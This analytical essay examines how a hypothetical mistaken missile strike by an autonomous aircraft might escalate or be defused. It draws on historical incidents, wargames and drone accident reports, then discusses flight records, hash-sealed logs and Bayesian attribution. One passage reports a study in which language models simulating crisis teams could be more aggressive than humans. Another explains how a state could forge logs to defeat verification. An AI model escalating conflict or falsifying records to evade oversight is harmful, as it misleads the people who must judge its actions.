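| US cruiser shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | 290 | Iran sued in the International Court of Justice |
| US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | China suspended military talks |
| Chinese fighter and US surveillance plane collide, 2001 | 1 | China detained the US crew |
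| India accidentally fires a missile into Pakistan, 2022 | 0 | Pakistan protested |

None of these incidents led to a war between the two states, even when many people died. The injured governments had other reasons for restraint. The United States favoured Iraq in its war with Iran when Iraq hit the Stark, and Iran was exhausted by that war when it lost the airliner. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* notes that in 1999 China had a much smaller military and friendlier relations with the United States than it has today, and suggests that a similar bombing now might start a war.

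The list may also make mistakes look safer than they are. People remember an incident like the Belgrade bombing as an accident partly because no war followed. If one had, they might remember it as the war's first attack, and historians might still be arguing about whether it was deliberate.

In 1964, a misreading in the Gulf of Tonkin contributed to a wider war. On 4 August, the crews of two US destroyers reported a North Vietnamese attack, based largely on radar and sonar readings. The United States bombed North Vietnam the next day, and Congress soon authorised further force. A historian at the US National Security Agency later concluded that nobody had attacked the ships that night. But North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the destroyers two days earlier, and US officials had already been considering air strikes. The false report mattered because leaders were prepared to believe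 it and had plans ready.

### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether officers respond less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team played US military planners and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams had lost an unarmed MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three had lost an MC-12 and the four people aboard.

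None of the teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike, but all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. Some participants joked about the loss, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator". Yet most of these teams thought doing nothing would make the United States look weak.

The teams that lost a crew were angrier, but they still tried to limit the fighting. One chose to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another targeted aircraft hangars to reduce the risk of killing people. Two planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

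Seven teams are too few to estimate how often real governments would act this way, but a split this complete is unlikely to be due to chance. If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, there was a 1 in 35 chance that they would be the three that had lost a crew.

Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US military officers about a similar case. Each chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the crewed aircraft's pilot survived. This suggests that officers respond to the danger to a pilot as well as to deaths.

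All the evidence comes from people connected with the US military. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) raises the question of how Chinese or Russian officers would respond to losing one of their own aircraft. Elected leaders may also weigh public opinion more heavily than officers do.

Restraint can also make incidents more common. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders may be more willing to shoot down drones if they expect little retaliation. In a later book, described by Space Daily, he writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", meaning that they give states options less serious than attacking people. A dispute could then involve more shots, each less dangerous than one that kills a crew.

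### The drone Iran shot down in 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. The US government said the drone was over international waters, and Iran said it had entered Iranian airspace. President Trump approved strikes in response, reportedly on radars and missile batteries, but called them off shortly before they were due. He said he had learned that about 150 people might die, which would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead.

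The drone had cost about $130 million, but Trump stressed that nobody was in it and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that because the aircraft was a drone, its loss did not lead to a broader war. That is plausible, but one case cannot rule out other reasons, such as Trump's reluctance to start a war in the Middle East. The strikes also nearly happened, so the lack of a crew did not guarantee restraint.

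The same pattern appeared in 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

### When the uncrewed aircraft does the killing

In the strait, these findings suggest restraint mainly from A. It has lost an aircraft with nobody on board, so its leaders would probably feel little pressure to avenge it. But B has lost sailors, so its leaders are closer to the position of the three teams that lost a crew, all of which recommended strikes.

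B's leaders could decide that shooting down the aircraft was enough retaliation. But participants in Lin-Greenberg's games tended to want a response that matched the harm, and losing one uncrewed aircraft is a much smaller harm than losing several sailors. B might therefore attack the airfield that launched the aircraft. If that attack killed A's personnel, A's leaders would lose their main reason for restraint, which was that none of their own people had died. The wargames ended after one decision, so their results do not indicate whether A would then retaliate.

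The games also involved a deliberate attack. B's leaders might respond more mildly if they accepted that the strike was a mistake, although A would have trouble proving it.

A second crisis between the United States and Iran suggests that one death can lead to a series of attacks. On 27 December 2019, rockets hit a base in Iraq and killed an American contractor. The US government blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it two days later. After protesters attacked the US embassy in Baghdad, a US drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani on 3 January. Iran fired missiles at bases housing US troops on 8 January. Hours later, an Iranian air-defence crew, on alert for a US counter-attack, mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a threat and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board.

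The same president had called off strikes on Iran six months earlier, when nobody had died. Unlike a mistaken strike, the rocket attack was deliberate, and it followed others. Even so, the exchange shows how one death can start a series of responses, and how an alert can lead to another deadly mistake. Both governments then stepped back, so the exchange did not become a full-scale war.

### Wargames with autonomous weapons

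Two published games resemble the strait scenario more closely because they included weapons that could act on their own. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes one in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players signaled resolve and commitment by changing how much autonomy they gave their systems. The researchers concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A commander who switched to autonomous fire to look resolute might therefore remove the person most likely to notice that the other side was backing down.

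RAND calls the study exploratory, and it is based on a single game. It can show that players may escalate in this way, but not how often they would, or whether they would also have escalated with crewed forces.

Jacquelyn Schneider directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, and has run games about AI and crises for several years. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a participant's account of one of these games, played in late 2025. US congressional-style staffers and China specialists took the roles of senior Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. They had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of all China's ships in the region. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

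The participant's team switched the system on but required human approval before it fired. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned, fired on a US vessel and killed US personnel. American politicians called for retaliation, US ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the US president came close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan.

That sequence closely resembles the strait scenario, but it came from the game's script, so it shows what Schneider's team considered plausible, not how American leaders would respond. The players' own decisions are better evidence. Every group kept the system under human approval, however dangerous the crisis became. The account doesn't give the number of groups or players, and Americans playing Chinese generals may not make the same choices Chinese generals would.

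The two games had different results on whether leaders would use more autonomy under pressure. RAND's players changed the settings to signal resolve, and Schneider's did not. The games had different scenarios and took place years apart, so the difference may have nothing to do with a change in attitudes.

Max Lamparth, Schneider and colleagues ran a larger experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national security experts played a fictional US–China crisis. The researchers then used large language models to simulate the same teams and tested how changes to the scenario affected their choices. The models' choices were broadly similar to the human teams', but they differed on individual actions and could be more aggressive. The results help in judging whether leaders should take advice from such models in a crisis. They are less useful for understanding a mistaken strike, because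 the experiment mainly compared people with models, not responses to an accident with responses to a deliberate attack.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

The May 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan is a real case of one nuclear-armed state attacking another's radars. On 22 April, gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May, India attacked nine sites that it described as militant camps, and Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets.

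The next day, India said Pakistan had tried to hit Indian military sites overnight with drones and missiles. It said its forces had responded by targeting Pakistani air-defence radars in several places and had knocked out a system at Lahore. Pakistan's military said it had shot down about 25 Harop loitering munitions, and that one had wounded four soldiers near Lahore. Neither account establishes which weapon hit which radar, or how much of the search for targets the weapons did themselves.

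The case shows that an attack on radars need not lead directly to full-scale war, even between nuclear powers. It does not show how a state would respond to a mistake, because both governments presented their attacks as deliberate. The fighting still grew on 10 May, when India struck several Pakistani air bases and Pakistan launched a large counter-attack, before the two countries agreed to a ceasefire later that day. A Pakistani commander who took the loss of the radars on 8 May as a warning of attacks on air bases would have been right within two days, whether or not India had already planned those attacks.

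Observers disagree about the part loitering munitions played. Lin-Greenberg's general argument implies that weapons without crews made each exchange less provocative than another air battle, because both sides could respond without risking pilots. Altmann and Sauer, by contrast, argue that such weapons make it politically easier to use force because they put no soldiers at risk. During the fighting, the Indian defence analyst Manoj Joshi told the BBC that the drone exchanges might signal either escalation or de-escalation.

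Both arguments may be partly right. The munitions may have made individual attacks less serious while making it easier to attack more often and over a wider area. In this case, their effect can't be separated from that of the jets, the missiles and the killings in April. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* also reports that misinformation on social media obscured events on the battlefield and drove both sides towards more aggressive positions.

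### What would make the strike more or less dangerous

Deaths increase the risk of war, but the number of dead does not determine the response. In March 2010, the South Korean patrol ship Cheonan sank near a disputed sea border, killing 46 sailors. Investigators blamed a North Korean torpedo, and South Korea responded by cutting trade with the North. In December 2019, the United States began air strikes after one death. B's leaders would be more likely to hold back if they feared a war would kill far more of their people than had died on the ship.

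The radar's importance affects how B's military would interpret the strike. Another ship can fill the gap if a patrol ship loses its radar, but losing an early-warning radar that covers a capital or a missile base could leave B unable to see an attack. Its commanders would then have a stronger reason to act before they lost anything else.

Forces on alert can respond sooner, which protects them in a real attack but gives them less time to recognize a false alarm. The Iranian crew that shot down the Ukrainian airliner had good reason to be on alert, since Iran had just fired missiles at US troops. After the strike in the strait, both states would probably raise their alert levels. If A then sent another autonomous aircraft with the same software and rules, it would encounter more fire-control radars, and the chance of a second mistaken launch would rise.

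Nuclear weapons can discourage retaliation, because leaders know it might lead to nuclear war. But they add to the danger if the radar also helps protect nuclear forces, or if B's leaders think A is trying to disarm them. Horowitz argues that states confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike have less reason to take dangerous risks with AI. A state with few nuclear weapons, or with bases close to the strait, might be less confident. RAND found that a single technology is rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together worsen older problems. An autonomous aircraft would worry B more if A also had fast, accurate missiles that could exploit a gap in B's radar coverage.

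The time leaders have before the next decision may matter most, because it affects all the other factors. South Korea's investigators took about two months to report on the Cheonan, and by then the pressure for immediate retaliation had eased. That November, North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. South Korean guns returned fire within 15 minutes, partly because the shells were still falling and nobody doubted who had fired them. In the strait, the aircraft is gone and the attack is over, so if B's leaders were confident that no second missile was coming, they could take days to decide.

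## What records would explain the strike, and how are they lost?

Even with days to decide, B's leaders could not learn why the aircraft fired unless the right records survived. Jamming had cut the data link, so the most important records existed only on board and went down with the aircraft. A could have reduced that loss at modest cost, for example by having the aircraft send a short summary as it fired. But no recorder on the aircraft could show what the ship's crew intended.

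### What investigators would need

A full diagnostic log combines several records, which help with different questions.

| Record | What it would help establish | Where copies might exist |
|---|---|---|
| Raw radar signals, or measurements of each pulse | What the ship was transmitting | The aircraft; other aircraft, ships and shore stations in range |
| Classifier inputs and scores | What the software took the radar to be, and how close the alternatives came | The aircraft |
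| Software and emitter-library versions | Whether engineers can reproduce the error, and whether the library was out of date | The aircraft; A's base; the manufacturer |
| Rules loaded before flight | Whether the launch met the conditions A's commanders had set | The aircraft; A's base |
| Operator messages | Whether anyone ordered the attack or tried to stop it | The aircraft; the control station |
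| Link status | When contact failed, and whether an operator could have intervened | The aircraft; the control station |
| Weapon commands | Whether the software ordered the launch, and when | The aircraft |

If the log showed short bursts from a rotating beam, that would suggest the aircraft had mislabelled a search radar. A beam held steadily on the aircraft would suggest that one of its rules treats tracking as an attack. A launch with no command from the software would suggest an electrical fault or an intruder. A log showing that someone had loaded the ship's position as a target before take-off would be evidence of a deliberate attack.

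Storing every raw signal is impractical. A receiver that takes two billion 12-bit samples a second would produce 3 gigabytes a second, or 108 terabytes over a ten-hour patrol. The aircraft could instead log a 16-byte description of each pulse. At 15,000 pulses a second, the rate at which Agnihotri and Kaur's software worked, ten hours of descriptions would fill less than 9 gigabytes. But the descriptions leave out fine detail, and if the receiver measures a pulse wrongly, the log will contain the wrong measurement.

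As a compromise, the aircraft could store all the pulse descriptions and keep the raw signal in a loop that overwrites itself, saving the last minute whenever the software raises an alarm. That minute would take up 180 gigabytes, which fits on a small solid-state drive.

### Where the records are, and how they disappear

The aircraft holds the fullest record, which B's missile may destroy. Any memory chips that survive the explosion sink with the wreckage, and A may not know exactly where to search if its link to the aircraft failed long before the crash.

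The control station keeps the operator's messages and whatever the aircraft sent before losing contact. Even without jamming, an ordinary link would be too slow for the raw signal: at 10 megabits a second, sending one minute of it would take 40 hours. The pulse descriptions need only about 2 megabits a second, but they would compete for the link with video, which operators usually prefer.

A jammer overwhelms a receiver. A jammer near the aircraft may block orders from shore while the aircraft's transmissions still reach a satellite, so operators can lose command of an aircraft and still receive its data. In the strait, communications failed in both directions.

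Other aircraft and ships might have recorded the patrol ship's radar if they were in range and receiving on the right frequency. Their recordings could show whether the radar was searching or tracking, but not how A's software had classified it.

The patrol ship would have the best evidence of what its own crew were doing. Its combat system may have recorded the radar's settings, the aircraft's track and any preparation to fire a missile. But A's missile homed in on the radar, so it may have destroyed those records and killed the people who could explain them. Copies may survive deeper inside the ship, or on other ships that received its radar picture.

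Militaries also make their own data hard to recover, because a rival may reach a crashed aircraft first. They can encrypt the log, but if the only copy of the key was on board, A's engineers can't read it either. Erasing the log is more secure but leaves nothing for anyone to examine.

US forces sometimes destroy the aircraft as well. In August 2025, an MQ-9 Reaper, a large remotely piloted drone, lost engine power and made a forced landing in the Middle East. U.S. Air Force investigators report that the military removed sensitive equipment and demolished the rest of the wreckage on site. The investigators still traced the failure to a chafed wire in the fuel control unit. The pilot kept control for nearly ten minutes during the descent, according to Task & Purpose, a US military news site, so the link to the aircraft was still working then.

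A loitering munition that hits its target also destroys its own log. If a Harpy hit the wrong radar, investigators might recover fragments and the instructions A's crew had loaded, but the record of its final search would survive only if the munition had transmitted it before impact.

### What US investigators learned from lost drones

Reports on US drone losses show that a data link can preserve detailed records of a failure. In December 2024 an MQ-9 fell into the Mediterranean, and nobody recovered it. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) reconstructs the failure from data logs. At 17:00:18 GMT the engine's torque, or turning force, dropped to zero within one second. The crew pushed the throttle to full power 28 seconds later, without effect. Sensors detected metal in the engine oil at 17:16, and the link failed at 17:23:02, when the aircraft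 was close to the water.

The logs also contained different engine speeds from two control units. The manufacturer, General Atomics, found that both were accurate, which was possible only if the propeller had come loose from the engine. The investigators therefore established that a coupling had failed. General Atomics thought a worn retaining ring was the most likely cause, because such rings had failed before, but the board could not confirm this without the wreckage.

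U.S. Air Force investigators were also unable to determine the exact cause of two losses in 2023. After an MQ-9 came down in the sea in May, they could not tell which of several mechanical failures had damaged its engine. After a forced landing in November, the manufacturer recreated the fault in tests and narrowed the cause to two possibilities, but the investigators could not choose between them without the parts.

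These aircraft were still sending data when they failed. The strait case is more like the loss of an MQ-1B Predator, an older armed drone, on 4 September 2017. It was flying normally at 13,000 feet, about 16 hours into a mission, when its video and command links failed within a minute of a new crew taking over. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the crew worked through their emergency checklist while radar controllers and a fighter aircraft searched for the drone. Nobody identified it with certainty, and the wreckage was still missing when the investigation ended almost a year later.

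The board had the logs from the crew's control station, but they showed no malfunction or reason for the loss of contact. The aircraft should have then flown a preset emergency route, but the board could not establish whether it did. Investigators in the strait would also lack a record of what the aircraft did after losing contact, and in their case someone would have died during that period.

They also could not assume that A's aircraft had followed its instructions. Two weeks earlier, another Predator had lost its satellite link over Turkey and crashed without attempting its emergency route, as Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) reports.

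Investigators learn more when only part of the link fails or related equipment survives. In August 2023, an MQ-9 lost the signal from its control station as it touched down. U.S. Air Force investigators still determined that the aircraft had aborted the landing automatically and that the crew had then failed to check the throttle and pitch settings.

In 2013, the crew of an MQ-9 over Lake Ontario switched off their command link so that a second crew could take control. The aircraft's navigation system then failed, and a few seconds later its autopilot began a turn that rolled it upside down. U.S. Air Force investigators found "clear and convincing evidence" that navigation failures had contributed to the crash. WAER (2014), a public radio station in New York State, reports that General Atomics tested two navigation units previously removed from the same aircraft, and that one failed repeatedly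 in the cold.

A's engineers could do something similar with software, and a second copy of a program can be identical to the first, whereas two navigation units may have worn differently. But the engineers would still need to know what signals the lost copy had received. Explaining a mistaken classification may require a record of thousands of pulses, while an engine failure can leave a recognisable pattern in a few measurements, such as torque and speed.

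### What happened to the data on the Black Sea drone?

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted a US MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. According to U.S. Air Forces Europe's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023), one fighter struck the drone's propeller, and US forces had to bring the drone down at sea.

CNN then reported, citing two US officials, that the operators had remotely wiped the drone's sensitive software as it descended. European Security & Defence's *Tensions raised in Black Sea region after downing of US MQ-9* (2023) attributes the claim to those officials. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *CNN* (2023) says more cautiously that operators "took steps to erase" the software, which leaves open whether they succeeded. The Ukrainian outlet Babel also repeated CNN's report (Yarmolenko, in *CNN*). All three outlets were relaying CNN's report,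 so they do not independently confirm it. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said Russia would have little ability to gain useful intelligence from the wreckage, but he did not specify what the operators had erased.

The reports mention software, not flight records, so they do not establish that anyone destroyed evidence about the collision. But they do show why a military might, since a drone's software can reveal how it communicates and what its sensors can detect. A log of radar signals would also reveal which radars the drone could recognise.

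The dispute over the collision also shows what transmitted data can establish. Russia denied that its fighters had touched the drone. The US government released video from the drone in which a fighter approaches and dumps fuel, the picture breaks up, and the propeller later appears damaged. The video supports the US account of a collision, although it does not show the moment of contact. According to Michigan Public (2023), General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, said the intercept was intentional but he did not yet know whether the contact was too.

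The US would have been slow to recover the aircraft. Milley put the depth at 4,000 to 5,000 feet (about 1,200 to 1,500 metres). The US Navy's salvage equipment was in Maryland, and according to Scientific American, the military would have had to hire a commercial ship in the Black Sea and weld the equipment to its deck. Russia's fleet was already nearby. A Crimean outlet, citing a source close to the Russian defence ministry, said Russia had retrieved debris from a depth of 900 metres within days. In the strait, B might also reach the wreckage first, and A's engineers might doubt anything B claimed to have found in it.

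### What surviving records can reveal

Records can show that honest witnesses are mistaken. When the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking aircraft might. US Navy investigators found from the ship's combat system recording that the airliner had been climbing steadily since take-off. Crew members also believed that it had sent a military identification code, but the recording contained only a civilian one.

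The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted what the crew perceived. If the ship had sunk with its data, the crew's account might have made the shot look much more reasonable. But the data alone could not explain why trained people misread correct information on their screens, so investigators had to interview the crew.

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones that may have chosen their own target attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of Molniya attack drones. These had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the attacking group was not transmitting radio signals. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe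 these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

The investigators also recovered small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars each. The data on them were unencrypted. Ukrainian officials said the data included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. An operator apparently chose a place, such as a petrol station, and the drone looked for a target there, such as propane tanks.

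Accounts differ on which drone the computer came from. Meduza reports that Ukrainian officials attributed the unencrypted data to the drone that hit the city. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, says Ukrainian experts found the computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. Reporters photographed the computers in two largely intact drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model, but the published pictures do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. If the data came from another drone, they are good evidence of how this type of drone works but weaker evidence of what the drone that hit the city did.

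Even with the right computer, investigators might not be able to explain the deaths. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the drone had been sent to destroy propane tanks, failed to clear a building, and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, the drone may have selected the intended target and hit the building on the way. A list of the objects it had learned to attack would not show whether this happened or whether it mistook people for tanks. Investigators would need the images and commands from its last seconds, and none of these accounts mentions such a record.

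Jamming prevents a drone from sending its data but not from storing them, and the stored data could survive if the drone fails to explode, as some did at Zaporizhzhia. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also argues that on missions under electronic jamming it is impossible to verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. That is a fair description of a drone that keeps no log, or one whose log nobody can recover, but it goes too far as a general rule.

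### Why a complete log may not explain the decision

If A's aircraft used a neural network to classify radars, a complete log would show the network's input signals and output label, but it might not show why the network produced that label. A network multiplies its inputs by many learned weights, adds the results and repeats this through many layers. Engineers could record every intermediate value and still not find an understandable reason, such as "the pulses arrived too quickly for a search radar".

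Investigators can learn more by replaying the logged inputs through the same software on the ground. If it again labels the patrol ship's radar as missile guidance, they have reproduced the error and can vary the inputs to see when the label changes. For example, they might gradually lengthen the interval between pulses or remove reflections. If removing a faint reflection changes the label to "search radar", that reflection was probably part of the cause. These tests show what the label depended on, and that may be enough to prevent a repeat.

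The replay must match the original closely. A later update to the software or library could hide the error, so A would need to preserve the exact versions the aircraft used. The software may also combine the latest pulses with pulses from several minutes earlier, so replaying only the last ten seconds could give a different result. Processors that do many calculations at once may add numbers in a different order each time, which causes tiny rounding differences. These rarely matter when one label scores far above the rest, but they can change the result when the top two scores are almost equal.

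Reproducing the error would be strong evidence that the software could have made it, and A could repeat the demonstration in front of others. The demonstration would not show that A's commanders were unaware of the fault before the flight. For that, investigators would need test reports and the correspondence about them.

### Getting the record off the aircraft

Airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the military recovered one from the Tornado shot down in 2003. A recorder typically weighs about 5 kg, which is 0.1% of the weight of a five-tonne aircraft but 5% of the weight of a 100 kg loitering munition, where it would displace fuel or explosive. Buying, installing and testing recorders would add thousands of dollars per aircraft, a small share of the price of a jet but a larger share for a cheap drone.

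A recorder that survives a crash is useful only if someone can find it. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, and search teams recovered its recorders from about 3,900 metres down almost two years later. Both were readable, but B's leaders could not wait that long for the data.

An ejectable recorder, like those on some US Navy fighters, separates from the aircraft in a crash, floats and transmits a radio signal, so nobody has to search for it in deep water. But B's ships can follow the signal too, which gives A more reason to worry that B will capture the log. A missile may also destroy the aircraft before the recorder gets clear.

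Public-key encryption would ease that worry. The aircraft would carry a key that can encrypt the log but not decrypt it, and A would keep the decryption key ashore. B could then recover the recorder but not read it, so the aircraft would not need to erase anything. B would still depend on A to release the contents, which A may have reasons to withhold.

Sending a short summary at the time of launch avoids the search altogether. A message of 1,000 bytes has room for the leading classifications and their scores, a sample of the pulse measurements, the rule that permitted the launch and the software version. It can also get through jamming that blocks video, because a radio that sends fewer bits can put more energy into each one. If a radio spreads its signal over 10 megahertz, its advantage over a jammer is roughly the bandwidth divided by the data rate:

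10,000,000 / 1,000 = 10,000

at 1,000 bits a second, compared with an advantage of only 1 at 10 million bits a second. At the slower rate the summary would take 8 seconds to send. The aircraft would not have to delay its shot, since its missile needs 40 seconds to reach the ship and B would need time to respond. Transmitting can reveal an aircraft's position, but one that has just launched a missile has little left to hide.

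A strong enough jammer would still block the message. A summary also leaves out much of what a replay would need. Before it crashed, Flight 447 automatically sent 24 maintenance messages. Investigators learned from these messages that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they needed the recorders to learn how the pilots had responded.

A could also have the aircraft copy its log to a second aircraft nearby over a short-range link. If the second aircraft had its own receiver, it could also record the patrol ship's radar, which would help investigators check whether the first receiver was faulty. This is the most expensive remedy, because A must keep two aircraft in the air. B might also see a pair of armed aircraft as a greater threat and shoot down both.

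### How a hash seals a record

A surviving log would not convince B's investigators if A could have edited it. A cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, can rule out later editing. Anyone who applies the same method to the same file gets the same code. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The code for "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the beginning to ef537f25, and the rest of the code changes just as much.

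A could use a hash as follows:

1. The aircraft finishes a section of its log, adds a long random number and calculates the hash.
2. It sends the 64 characters ashore, and A publishes them or deposits them with someone B trusts, who notes the time.
3. A keeps the log and the random number secret.
4. If B later disputes the strike, A hands over both.
5. B's experts calculate the hash themselves and compare it with the one A deposited. If the two match, nobody has changed the log since the deposit.

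A might cheat by preparing two logs with the same hash, one true and one false, and deciding later which to release. With SHA-256, finding such a pair should take about 2^128 attempts, or 3 × 10^38. A computer making a billion billion attempts a second would need roughly ten trillion years.

The random number prevents B from guessing the log's contents. Without it, B could hash every plausible version of a short record, such as "operator approved" and "operator did not approve", and see which hash matched.

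The hash doesn't preserve the log. If the aircraft sends the 64 characters and then sinks, A has no log to check against them. A therefore also needs a recorder, a summary or a copy of the log on another aircraft.

### The glass box

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed using hashes to check whether a person had ordered an attack. They were writing for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers, about a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely operated ones. They wanted inspectors to check attacks afterwards because inspecting software beforehand would not work well, since a state could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

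In their scheme, the control station records the data shown to the operator, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The state keeps this record, and a separate device stores only the record's hash and the time. The device is called a "glass box", in contrast to a "black box", because its hardware and software would be open to everyone.

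Immediately after the attack, the control station sends the hash and time to a second glass box on the weapon, which has recorded when the weapon fired. If the command came before the shot and the hash arrived over the link, inspectors have evidence that the weapon was in contact with its operator. An international organisation would periodically download the hashes and could later request the full record of a suspicious attack.

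In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) argues that keeping these records would add a negligible amount to the cost of the weapons, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks. He expects states to release the records months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting. For weapons that destroy themselves, he suggests sending the pre-attack data to the control station at once and storing the hashes of that data there.

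The scheme would work poorly in the strait case. A's aircraft had no operator command to record, its link was down, and its glass box would have sunk before anyone could download its data. The control station's box would contain no code for the launch, which is consistent with A's claim that nobody ordered the attack, but also with A having sent an order through another channel or loaded one before take-off. To suit this case, the scheme would have to record the software's decision instead of the operator's and send the hash out before the aircraft was lost.

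Gubrud and Altmann also suggest that a state could reveal selected details of an attack. One hash for the entire log would not allow that, because checking it requires the entire log. A would have to hash each part separately to release the pulse measurements and the rule for firing while keeping the emitter library secret. B's experts could verify the released parts, but the rest might still contain something important.

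Altmann acknowledges that nobody has studied cheating systematically. The simplest way to cheat is to put false data in the log before calculating the hash. A hash proves only that a record has not changed since a certain time, so it would not expose the false data. If A planned the attack, its programmers could have written a log of a fictitious misclassification before take-off and had the aircraft send that log's hash on launch. A could also deposit several hashes and later reveal only the log that suited it, unless the rules allowed only one numbered hash per flight section. Even a genuine log could mislead if a third party had imitated a missile radar and the aircraft recorded the imitation.

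B could check part of A's log against its own evidence. If another of B's ships had recorded the patrol ship's radar, the pulse times and frequencies should match those in the log, after allowing for the different distances. A would find it hard to invent thousands of pulses that matched a recording it had never seen. But A could attach genuine radar data to a false account of how the software had responded. B's experts could expose this only by running the data through A's software, which A would be reluctant to give them.

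## How does a missing record affect blame and de-escalation?

Without A's log, B's leaders could probably establish within hours that A's aircraft had fired the missile, but they might never learn why it fired or whether anyone in A had wanted it to. They would have to judge A's explanation partly by what A did next. Past incidents suggest that governments can show restraint without a full explanation, and publishing a recording often doesn't end a dispute.

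### Whose aircraft, what cause and whose intention?

Attribution involves three questions: whose aircraft it was, what made it fire, and whether anyone intended the strike.

Ownership is usually the easiest fact to establish. B's radars may have tracked the aircraft from A's coast, and floating debris may carry serial numbers. A also conceded ownership when it announced that its aircraft had malfunctioned. If A had said nothing, B might have had more trouble proving whose aircraft it was. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study of how rivals could avoid incidents between uncrewed systems, lists which state operates a system among the facts that others can't readily verify, because several countries may have bought the same model.

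Without the record, the cause is harder to find, because fragments of an aircraft look much the same whether its software made an error or an officer ordered the attack.

| What made the aircraft fire | Who might have intended the strike | What would help establish it |
|---|---|---|
| An error in the software or its rules | Nobody, unless A's leaders knew of the fault and hoped for an incident | The log; earlier test reports |
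| Deception by an imitated radar signal | Whoever sent the imitation | The log's pulse measurements; B's own recordings |
| Intrusion into the aircraft's software or data link | The intruder | The log's commands; copies of the software |
| An order | A's leaders, or an officer acting without their approval | Operator messages; testimony |

Knowing the cause would not always reveal the intention. If investigators found an order, they would still have to find out who gave it and whether A's government had approved it. They could also rule out one kind of deception without finding the cause. For example, B's recordings might show that nobody had imitated a missile radar near the ship, but error, intrusion and an order would all remain possible.

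In a reply published with Sisson's proposal, Sun Chenghao says that distinguishing a genuine failure from a deliberate hostile act is critical to avoiding escalation. He suggests building technical checks into the channels that governments use in a crisis, but doesn't specify how they would work. Such a check would need data from the aircraft, and there is none in the strait case.

### How much is a denial worth?

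A's government would announce a malfunction after an accident, but to avoid retaliation it might also announce one after a deliberate attack. B therefore learns very little from the announcement.

Bayes' rule, used earlier for radar alarms, can show how little. Let *d* be the chance, before any new evidence, that the strike was deliberate. Let *x* be the chance of seeing a piece of evidence if it was deliberate, and *y* the chance of seeing the same evidence if it was an accident. After B's analysts see the evidence, the chance that the strike was deliberate becomes

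*dx* / (*dx* + (1 − *d*)*y*).

Suppose they start at 30%. All the inputs here are invented, since nobody has the data to estimate them.

| What B's analysts learn | Chance of this if deliberate | Chance of this if accidental | New chance that the strike was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A announces a malfunction | 90% | 95% | 29% |
| A produces a convincing log | 5% | 80% | 3% |
| A produces no log, although one should exist | 95% | 20% | 67% |
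| A produces no log, and none could have survived | 100% | 100% | 30% |

For the convincing log, the calculation is

0.3 × 0.05 / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.015 / 0.575 ≈ 0.03.

The log is persuasive because a deliberate attacker could rarely produce one. If A could forge a convincing log 40% of the time, a log would lower the figure only to about 18%. Sealing the record with a hash and checking it against B's own recordings would make forgery harder.

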